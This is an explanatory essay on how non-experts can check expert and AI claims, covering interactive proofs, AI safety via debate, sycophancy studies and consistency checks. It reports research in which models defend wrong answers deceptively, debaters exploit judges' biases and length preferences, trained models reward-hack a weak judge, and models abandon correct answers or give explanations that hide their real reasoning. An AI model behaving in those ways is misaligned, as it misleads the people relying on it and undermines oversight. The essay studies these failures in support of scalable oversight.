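A changed answer is evidence of an earlier mistake only if witnesses change wrong answers more often than right ones. The psychologists Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne cross-examined five- and six-year-olds about a visit to a police station and found that the children were just as likely to change correct answers as wrong ones. Their changed answers therefore should not affect anyone's opinion of whether the first answers were right. Repeating a question without pressure can be more useful. In the memory experiments reported in *That's not what you said the first time*, details that people recalled on one occasion but not on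 another were less likely to be accurate.

Even when cross-examination brings out the right facts, listeners may not know how to use them. In another experiment, 128 people watched testimony from accurate and mistaken eyewitnesses. Some of the witnesses had been told, after identifying a suspect, that they had picked the right person. Under cross-examination, most of the witnesses admitted that this feedback might have influenced their recollections, but people who saw the cross-examination were no better at telling the accurate witnesses from the mistaken ones.

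*An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* lists three conditions for cross-examination to work as a safeguard. The lawyer must know what makes an identification unreliable, the jurors must know enough to see why the lawyer's questions matter, and the jurors must be able to apply that knowledge to the case. A novice who questions an expert alone has to do the work of both lawyer and juror, usually without the knowledge either needs. The experiments tested memory, not expertise, but an expert's answers are probably even harder to assess than an eyewitness's.

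### Testing an ability you lack

Random questions need much less knowledge. In a standard example, which *ZKPs* (2020) uses to introduce a family of security protocols, a color-blind man has two balls that look identical to him. A friend says that one is red and the other green. The man can test this without seeing any color:

1. He shows the friend one ball, then puts both behind his back.
2. He tosses a coin to decide whether to switch them.
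3. He shows a ball again and asks, "Did I switch?"
4. He repeats this as often as he likes.

If the balls differ in color, the friend can answer correctly every time. If they are the same color, the friend can only guess, with a 1 in 2 chance of being right each round. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. If the man began by thinking the odds were 1,000 to one against his friend's claim, then after 20 correct answers they should be about 1,000 to one in favor.

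The man cannot judge the colors of the balls, but he knows whether he switched them. The test works because his friend can reliably tell whether they were switched only by being able to tell the colors apart, which is the ability in dispute.

The friend must not be able to see or predict the switches. A mirror behind the man would ruin the test. Choosing without a coin might also ruin it, because people who try to choose at random tend to alternate too often. Someone testing an AI model this way must keep the record of coin tosses out of any file the model can read. Passing shows only that the friend can tell the balls apart. A small scratch on one ball would be enough for that, so the man should not conclude that one is red unless he has ruled out such differences.

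### Interactive proofs

Computer scientists have developed this idea into a general theory. The source is the "prover" and the tester is the "verifier", as in Kirchner and colleagues' training game. A procedure for questioning the prover is an interactive proof if it meets two conditions. A sufficiently capable prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability. Any prover, however clever or dishonest, has only a low probability of convincing the verifier of a false one. The verifier has limited computing power, but the prover's can be unlimited.

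*How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (2007) gives a mathematical version of the ball test. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs have the same structure if relabeling the points of one can turn it into the other. A source can prove that two graphs have the same structure by giving the relabeling. Nobody knows a short, easily checked proof that works for every pair with different structures. But the verifier can test a claim that the structures differ by secretly picking one of the two graphs, shuffling its labels and asking the source which one it came from. A capable source can always tell if the structures differ, but has to guess if they are the same, because the shuffled graph could then have come from either.

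In 1992 the computer scientist Adi Shamir published a proof that interactive proofs exist for every yes/no problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Interactive proofs can therefore establish many "no" answers that have no known short proof. In principle, if a source claims that no route through all of a delivery company's towns is shorter than 1,000 km, the company could question the source and be almost certain of catching a false claim.

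The procedure for such problems is more complicated than the ball test. According to *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?* (2012), a prover that lies about the original problem has to keep lying to pass the consistency tests, until it tells a lie simple enough for the verifier to check. The verifier forces the prover to do this by turning the problem into formulas, a method that Fortnow helped to develop. The prover commits to a formula, and the verifier then asks about its value at a random number. If the formula is a straight line, a wrong line crosses the right one at most once, so when the verifier picks from a million numbers, the wrong line gives a wrong value for at least 999,999 of them. If the verifier picks one of those, the prover must defend the wrong value in the next round.

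A source that fails an interactive proof may still be right. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, had AI models act as provers and computer programs as verifiers. Every claim was true, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the verifier in only about 21 of 40 tasks that involved several rounds of questions. In one set of runs, 7 of its 16 failures involved errors in following the protocol or using tools. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, went from 9 to 14 successes when its instructions included advice such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving enough time for the final answer.

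### When the verifier makes mistakes

The verifier in the classical theory is a program that never misreads an answer or gets tired. Zhang and colleagues adapt the theory to a person questioning an AI model. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The claim stays fixed, along with any records it refers to. The person chooses the highest acceptable probability of accepting a false claim, δ, and the largest number of rounds they can manage.
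2. In each round the person chooses a check, the model supplies the details and the person carries out the check.
3. If the check fails, the person rejects the claim. If it passes, the person multiplies an evidence score, which starts at 1, by 1/r. Here r is an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes the check.
4. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if the rounds run out first.

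The limit r depends on the check and on the person:

r = 1 − c(1 − q).

Here q is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check the person does correctly, and c is the lowest probability that the person does the check correctly.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. If the claim is false, each check multiplies the score by 1/r with probability at most r and otherwise reduces it to zero, so the score can't rise on average. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't rise on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so if δ is 5%, the person accepts the claim only once the score reaches 20.

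A true claim can also fail, because the model may give a poor answer or the person may make a mistake. If the model answers adequately with probability at least a in each round, a true claim passes n rounds with probability at least (a × c)^n, which falls as n rises. Suppose the color-blind man loses track of whether he switched the balls in 5% of rounds, and his friend never makes a mistake. Then q is 0.5, c is 0.95 and r is 0.525:

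| Rounds | Highest chance that a bluffer passes them all | Lowest guaranteed chance that a truthful friend does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 95% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.16% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.0003% | 36% |

With δ at 5%, the man can stop after five rounds. Continuing to 20 would protect him better against a bluffer but could make him reject a truthful friend more than half the time.

In this case he could avoid the problem by tolerating a few wrong answers, which Zhang and colleagues' protocol does not allow. If he accepts the claim when at least 16 of 20 answers are correct, a bluffer has a 0.6% chance of passing and a truthful friend has a 99.7% chance, as long as the friend's lapses are independent. Tolerating errors works here because a bluffer is wrong half the time, but it doesn't help when a false claim would pass almost every check.

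In Zhang and colleagues' main example, an AI model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, which means that it meets 100 requirements about speakers, rooms and times. If only one requirement fails, checking one at random has a 1/100 chance of finding it. An organizer who does each check correctly 90% of the time would need 332 passed checks to reach a score of 20, and would probably make about 33 mistakes. Checking each requirement once would be less work and, if done without mistakes, would show whether the claim is true.

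The organizer may also ask about anything that looks suspicious, but this protocol gives no extra credit toward acceptance for such questions. The model's answers affect what looks suspicious, so misleading answers could steer the organizer away from the conflict. If only a fifth of the checks are random and the rest follow the conversation, the required number of passed checks rises to 1,663.

Questioning one AI model freely, which researchers call consultancy, has no such guarantee but can still expose errors. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answers to 198 graduate-level science questions and told it to defend wrong ones against questions from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 6% of the wrong answers. When Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 9%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate run without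 instructions to deceive, Haiku accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 wrong first answers, or 15%. Sonnet's own mistakes may have been harder to spot because they were on harder questions.

### One fault among a thousand

Suppose a source claims that a plan meets 1,000 requirements, and a novice checks 59 different ones at random without making any mistakes. These checks will probably reveal a problem that affects 5% of the requirements, but not a single fault:

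| Requirements that fail | Chance that 59 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96% | 57 |
| 10 | 46% | 258 |
| 1 | 6% | 950 |

Passing 59 checks provides good evidence that the plan meets most of its requirements, but almost no evidence about whether it meets all of them. Whether meeting most of them is enough depends on what a single failure would do. One wrong entry in a survey of 1,000 households hardly changes the average, but one wrong clause in a contract may let the other side cancel it.

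In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) make this distinction precise for tasks that depend on many human judgments. They call a task robust if its result stays the same when a small share ε of the judgments is wrong. For robust tasks, they construct interactive proofs with a single AI prover in which the verifier spot-checks the judgments. In the most efficient version, the number of judgments the verifier needs grows with 1/ε but not with the size of the task. If the result instead depends on every judgment being right, and the judgments follow no pattern, the verifier has to check them all.

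Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistake could overturn would not mean much. They suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This reduces errors in judging a clause of a contract, but the contract still depends on that clause. A novice who can't check all 1,000 requirements could start with those whose failure would do the most damage. Someone who knew where the fault was could point to it, and the novice would then need one check instead of 950.

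### Why questioning an AI model is different

AI models often agree with users too readily, partly because people tend to prefer agreeable answers and developers train models on those preferences. A model may therefore abandon a correct answer when a user questions it. In a 2024 experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues, models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when a user asked whether they were sure.

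In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 210 questions about subjects such as health, law and history, then challenged the answers without offering evidence. The challenges ranged from mild doubt to "That's completely false." An AI judge classified the 32,340 replies. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. The split between kept and softened claims is uncertain, since two human annotators often disagreed about which was which.

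The models' tone was a poor guide to whether they had changed their claims. They validated the user, for example with an apology or praise, in 85% of replies. They apologized explicitly in 33% of replies, and in 59% of those they kept the same claim. One model gave 1989 as the year the Berlin Wall fell. When challenged, it replied "You are right!", apologized for the error and gave 1989 again.

The share of replies in which a model dropped its claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for DeepSeek 7B, a small older model. Size alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's high rate, because the equally small Qwen 2.5 7B dropped its claim in only about 2% of replies. All 14 models are older than today's strongest ones, whose rates may differ. About 96% of the answers to factual questions were right before the challenge, so a model that often dropped its claim on those questions was mostly abandoning correct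 answers. With so few wrong answers, the study provides little evidence about whether a challenge helps a model correct its mistakes.

The wording of a challenge also mattered. When a model had given advice, it was 6.7 percentage points less likely than average to keep its claim if the user questioned its right to advise, and 9.4 points more likely if the user attacked its evidence. After challenges to health advice, models referred the user to a doctor or another outside authority in 57% of replies. That may be sensible, but it doesn't help the user find out whether the original advice was right. Only 12% of all replies cited a named source, which is often the easiest thing for a novice to check.

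Testers can restart an AI model, unlike a human witness, so Alnasser and colleagues could put every challenge to the same first answer. By using the same method on questions with known answers, testers can measure how strongly a model's backing down indicates that its first answer was wrong. Suppose a model's first answers are right 80% of the time, and it backs down from 10% of challenges when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. The chance that its first answer was right then falls to 50% if it backs down and rises to 86% if it stands firm. If the model backed down equally often in both cases, the chance would stay at 80% either way.

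A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be as misleading as its visible reasoning. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. People also misdescribe their own reasoning, so the difference between models and people is one of degree. It is usually more useful to ask for something one can look up, such as where the prescribing guidelines give a certain dose.

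## Does it help to hear a second expert argue the other side?

A rival expert may know where the single fault in a long plan is and has a reason to point it out. Courts rely on this when each side calls its own expert witness. Some AI researchers want to do the same by having two AI systems argue against each other.

### Judging an exchange you can't follow

Goldman imagines a dispute in which one expert offers an apparent rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other presents, while the other never manages to rebut anything. A novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but Goldman thinks this "dialectical superiority" still gives the novice indirect justification for trusting the first expert more.

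Goldman doesn't mean mere debating skill, but a novice may be unable to tell the difference, so his warning about polish and coached witnesses applies here too. A rebuttal that only seems relevant impresses a novice as much as a sound one, so an expert who always finds something to say will seem superior. If the expert who seems superior is the better-informed one nine times out of ten, that impression is good evidence. Between two coached witnesses, the figure may be closer to five times out of ten, and the novice learns nothing from it.

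Two chatbots will rarely give a novice an exchange as one-sided as Goldman's, because each can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection.

### Narrowing a dispute to one point

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a procedure that depends less on the impression each side makes. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one said the most useful true things. Developers train both systems to win, in the hope that they will narrow their disagreement to something the judge can check.

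In one of their examples, a judge has to decide how many primes there are from 1 to 1,024. The right answer is 172. The judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but can't test a thousand.

1. Alice claims that there are 173 primes, and Bob disputes this.
2. Alice has to say how many are in each half of the range. She gives 97 for 1 to 512 and 76 for 513 to 1,024. Bob disputes the second figure.
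3. Alice divides those 76 into 38 from 513 to 768 and 38 from 769 to 1,024. Bob disputes the second figure again.
4. They go on halving the range. After ten halvings only the number 1,003 is left, and Alice has to maintain that it is prime.
5. The judge finds that 1,003 is 17 × 59, so Bob wins.

Alice can't avoid being caught by giving different figures. If her total is wrong, either at least one of her figures for the halves is wrong too, or they don't add up to her total, which the judge would notice. If she had given the right total, Bob would have had no false figure to dispute. The method also works for much larger ranges, since a trillion numbers take only about 40 halvings.

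Disputes outside mathematics can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about a large piece of software. A reviewer claims that one function gives a wrong result. The programmer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that uses code from a library. In the end they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, which the judge can look up without understanding the program.

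The judge in these examples has direct evidence only about the last point of the argument. Nobody showed the judge that there are 97 primes from 1 to 512. The judge accepts that figure because Bob, who wanted to win, did not dispute it. This is reasonable only if Bob would have known if the figure were wrong.

### What the theory assumes

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The delivery company, for example, can't check a source's claim that no route is shorter than 1,000 km, but an opponent who knows of a shorter one can win by naming it. A single objection settles the matter here, but longer debates are for cases where the objection may itself be open to dispute.

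Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) calculations can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with limited (polynomial) memory. Shamir's theorem about interactive proofs covers the same class. In those proofs the verifier asks a single source random questions, whereas in a debate the opponent chooses what to examine.

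The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They also worry that people judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. In the delivery example, an opponent who can't find the short route will say nothing, and the company may wrongly take the silence as a sign that no such route exists.

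"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which a computer program judged pictures of handwritten digits after seeing only six pixels of each. When the pixels were random, the program identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won for 88.9% of the pictures. The liar had to name a false digit at the start. Without that rule, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time, because the liar could change its story during the game.

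### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, which emerged in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't identify the faulty step.

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater who claims it is prime can pick some number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false. If an honest debater could always tell which one, they could use that knowledge to factor the number, so they can only say that there is a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater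 can say the same about the honest argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because the two arguments look so different. They had more difficulty with physics questions, where a dishonest debater could repeatedly choose a subclaim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and had about a 50% chance of being true otherwise. After many steps, the argument contained several false claims that each sounded like something an honest debater would say.

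Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano partly worked out two honest arguments, and about 30 claims covered less than half of each. Where the two sides still disagreed at the end, their confidence differed by no more than the gap between near certainty and 96%. To favor the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which is probably too much to ask.

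They conclude that a judge can trust only arguments in which a random search would find the flaw. An argument can meet this condition because it is short, or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. Spot-checks have the same limit, which adding a rival expert was supposed to remove. Many expert judgments don't meet the condition. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer from long experience, yet be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could verify step by step.

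### Putting the burden on the other side

One way to avoid the problem is to make the first debater write out the whole argument in advance. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate (2023)* shows that an honest debater can then win with a limited amount of computation. But the debaters lose the main advantage of debate, which is having to spell out only the disputed part.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change what the opponent has to do. Alice, the "prover", divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the "estimator", only has to state how likely each one is to be true, rather than refute any of them. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, gaining if she is right and losing if she is wrong. The debate moves to that subclaim, and a human judges the last one.

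Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can be certain that her argument fails even if he never finds the mistake.

The difficulty now falls on Alice, the honest prover, because Bob can also assign low probabilities to true subclaims. To be sure of winning, she needs a "stable" argument. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, for some small number ρ. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a ρ of 4 for the claim that most studies find a certain drug effective, if two-thirds of them do,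 because a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

If Alice has no stable argument, she loses even when her claim is true. This protects the judge from false claims, but the judge also rejects some true ones, much as Zhang and colleagues' organizer could reject a schedule that had no conflicts. Arguments that combine many pieces of uncertain evidence do best, and those that depend on getting a few exact facts right do worst. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the six authors later found and corrected the error.

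### What happened with human judges

In the first experiments, judges answered questions about a long text. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help the judges. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had skilled human debaters argue about a passage the judge could not see, and their judges did better than those who heard only one side. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found a similar benefit with AI debaters, and making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges further.

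Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the benefit of debate shrank when judges could read the passage that had been hidden from them. Some of the benefit had therefore come from debaters quoting the relevant lines, not from better judgment of the arguments. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges and hid nothing from them, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Novices are usually in this harder position, since they could read the same medical journal as the expert and still not know whom to believe.

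In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people who could see the question but knew little about the subject. They collected 507 human judgments on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate or a consultancy, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancies, one copy argued for one statement, which was false half of the time.

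| What people saw, and how the researchers counted answers | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote of a small group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but the result is weaker than it looks. The percentages in the second row fit 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 people. With a group that small, the true rate after a debate could be anywhere from about 47% to 68%, a range that includes the 50% expected from a coin toss. The debate group also began well below 50%, so some improvement would have occurred even if people had changed their answers at random. The nine-point difference between the final figures for debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

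The two voting rows come from a reanalysis of the same kind of judgments, not from a separate experiment. In the pooled data, 75% of the answers people gave after a debate with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right, compared with 61% of all answers. Only 28% of answers were that confident. When people discussed a debate with one another afterward, their accuracy stayed about the same.

Debate had mixed results for AI judges. Accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72% to 48% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. For Claude Sonnet 4 it fell from 85% to 79%, a change that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger models already knew most of the facts, so debate could add little. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief, debate made it slightly less accurate.

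### When a critic helps

Consultancy is easy to beat if the consultant defends a false answer half of the time, whereas real advisers usually argue for what they believe. Elasky and colleagues therefore had one AI model, the proposer, solve a problem and defend its solution. In the debate version, a critic first decided whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The problems were programming tasks and visual puzzles with known answers, and the judge could see everything.

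Each judge's score was its macro-F1, which averages how well it recognizes right answers and how well it recognizes wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference for the other two. The main benefit was that judges accepted fewer wrong answers.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to verify. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and once the critic had spoken, the judge did much less checking of its own and mostly summarized what the critic said. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and because both conditions were missing from the same two pairs, it is unclear whether each is necessary.

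Still, the second condition is a problem for Goldman's novice, who by definition can't verify most of what either expert says. A second expert helps most by giving the novice something to test, such as an input that makes a program fail. The length of the exchange mattered much less, since one critique provided nearly all of the benefit and letting the two sides reply to each other added nothing measurable.

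### When debaters train against a judge

AI debate is meant for training models, and training gives debaters many chances to discover a judge's weaknesses. Wen and colleagues found that training for human approval made wrong answers more convincing. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to exploit errors in whatever rewards it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents it. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on math problems with a weaker model as the judge, and did not use the correct answers to set the rewards.

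The judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse, but adding a critic kept the judge about as accurate as at the start. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and did not fall afterward. A model rewarded for correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Avoiding the later decline matters more than the higher peak, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

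Hearing a second expert's critique helped only after Kenton and colleagues limited its length. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favored long answers. A 150-word limit solved the problem but also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is probably the normal outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

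### Objections to debate

A debater could also exploit people's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about who had committed a crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. Verdicts moved toward that side by about nine percentage points, whether or not it accused the real culprit.

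The experiment probably exaggerates the danger. The researchers kept only debates in which such a tactic had already changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. They also rewrote only one side's arguments, so the opponent never got to point out the fallacy or the jargon. A real opponent could, but the judge would still have to see that the complaint was justified. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, and finding out which kinds of questions people can't judge well.

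Another objection applies even when the judge reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win with many different sets of true statements, and can choose the set that also serves some other purpose. For example, an adviser who rightly argues that a drug is safe could cite only one manufacturer's studies and leave the judge with a high opinion of that company. They support this with a mathematical model, not an experiment. They propose having the opponent look for a consistent slant over several rounds, which limits one form of the problem. In the drug example, the objection matters only if the judge will also choose between manufacturers.

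A third objection is to the theorems' assumption that AI systems are superior because they can calculate more than people can. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, think the advantage is more likely to come from facts the systems have learned about the world. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, probably because it has learned which shapes occur in nature. Knowledge of that kind may not break down into steps that a judge can follow. Barnes and Christiano make a similar point about experts who rely on experience.

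The hidden-text experiments partly answer this question. Their debaters had more information than the judge but no advantage in calculation, and debate helped because they could show the judge the relevant lines. Learned facts are therefore a problem mainly when there is no record or experiment to point to. An AI system that senses from millions of examples that one molecule is more promising than another may have no such evidence to show until a laboratory tests the molecule.

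Lechner and colleagues also prove that learning from debates can be very sensitive to bad verdicts. In some cases, a learner with a perfect judge makes at most d mistakes, but if the judge is wrong k times, the mistakes grow at least in proportion to d × k. In ordinary learning from labeled examples, k wrong labels add only a little more than k mistakes. The researchers also describe cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while two that cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

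### Letting the experts change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a form of cooperation based on human mediation. Two AI advisers who disagree look for the "crux", the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each turn, either may adopt the other's answer. They stop when they agree or run out of turns, and a weaker model, acting as judge, then gives the final answer. On difficult questions from science and other expert fields, the judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after standard debates.

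The rules explain part of the difference. The debaters had to keep defending their first answers, so the judge always faced a dispute, even when one side would have given in. In disagreement resolution, the judge usually accepts whatever the advisers agree on. Jiang and colleagues' analysis implies that accuracy then depends mostly on the advisers and very little on the judge. They assume the advisers are broadly honest and that their confidence is a reasonable guide to whether they are right.

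If those assumptions hold, a novice would do well to ask two disagreeing experts which point their disagreement depends on before choosing between them. The novice may be able to settle that point, just as the judge could look up the version of the software library. But if the experts agree on a wrong answer, neither will point out the mistake.

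## Is consistency or agreement evidence of truth?

If two statements contradict each other, a novice can tell that at least one is false without knowing which. If they are consistent, both may still be false, just as two experts who agree may share a mistake. Consistency can still be evidence of truth, though not proof, and the strength of that evidence depends on why the statements are consistent.

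### Finding errors without knowing the answers

A novice can draw out contradictions by questioning a source, but a program can look for them in thousands of answers at once. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, did this with AI models on questions that people can't answer reliably. One model was Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any human. Nobody can say whether its rating of a position is exactly right, but if White and Black swap positions and it becomes the other player's turn, the player to move should have the same chances as before.

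Leela rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). After this swap, its rating changed by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of 400,000 positions. Rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference when there are no pawns and castling is impossible, but Leela's rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. When the researchers used an algorithm to search for bad cases instead of choosing positions at random, they found up to nine times as many large errors.

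Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, language models that are now old. Some questions asked for forecasts of things that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-meter world record, which can't get slower. GPT-4's forecasts strongly violated this kind of rule on 16% of 50 questions, and GPT-3.5's on 42%. GPT-3.5 also decided whether 1,560 criminal suspects should get bail. It denied bail to 78 of them (5%) but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. At least one of the two decisions must be wrong in each of these cases, and one can see this without knowing who deserves bail.

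These tests reveal only errors that break the chosen rule. A chess program that rated every position as a draw would always pass them. Reducing one kind of contradiction may also leave others in place. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong contradictions between the two answers fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong contradictions between answers to differently worded versions of a question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That rise was only five questions, so it could be due to chance.

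Accurate sources can also contradict themselves. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reworded questions in ways that have a known effect on the answer, such as adding a double negation. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent across all versions of a question only 86.6% of the time. A contradiction therefore shows that a source has made a mistake, but not that it is usually wrong.

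### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Suppose a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning an election that only one can win. The forecaster should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the first candidate wins, and the same for a ticket on the second. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay $1 whoever wins. Such a guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows one exactly when it breaks the rules of probability.

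Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that this makes it possible to test an AI model's forecasts for coherence before the outcomes are known, but also emphasizes that perfectly coherent beliefs can be terrible. Removing a contradiction may improve accuracy only slightly, as measured by the Brier score, or average squared error. The forecaster who gives both candidates 60% has a score of 0.26 whoever wins, and changing both forecasts to 50% lowers it to 0.25. Forecasts of 90% and 10% are just as coherent, but they score 0.01 if the candidate given 90% wins and 0.81 if that candidate loses.

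Consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, developed a questionnaire that measures how well people apply the rules of probability. In three forecasting tournaments, people with higher scores were more accurate, and the questionnaire predicted accuracy better than any other personal trait the researchers measured.

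The relationship between consistency and accuracy is less uniform for AI models. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasters built on eight models against ten rules. One rule is that the probability of A, times the probability of B if A happens, must equal the probability that both happen. Forecasters that broke this rule less also had better Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlation was 0.60 on the first set but −0.36 on the second. A forecaster that assigns 50% to everything passes this check. The study also tested few forecasters, and better models may simply be better at both forecasting and logic.

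Paleka and colleagues tried removing contradictions from GPT-4o-mini's forecasts and found no reliable improvement, which suggests that consistency does not itself cause accuracy. The difficulty is that a contradiction does not show which forecast to change. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts can't both be right, because anyone who wins by 5% also wins by 1%. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the change makes it wrong.

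Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and revise them together. They compared it with other methods on forecasts by GPT-5.1:

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Reduction in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% | 100% |
| Revision by a language model without special training | +4.0% | 100% |
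| Average of ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | 42–53% |
| Revision by the trained model | −9.3% | 83–86% |

Of the two methods that removed every contradiction, one had the smallest improvement in accuracy and the other reduced it. Without the written reasoning, the trained model's improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. So contradictions are useful mainly for showing where to look for a mistake, and correcting the mistake takes further evidence.

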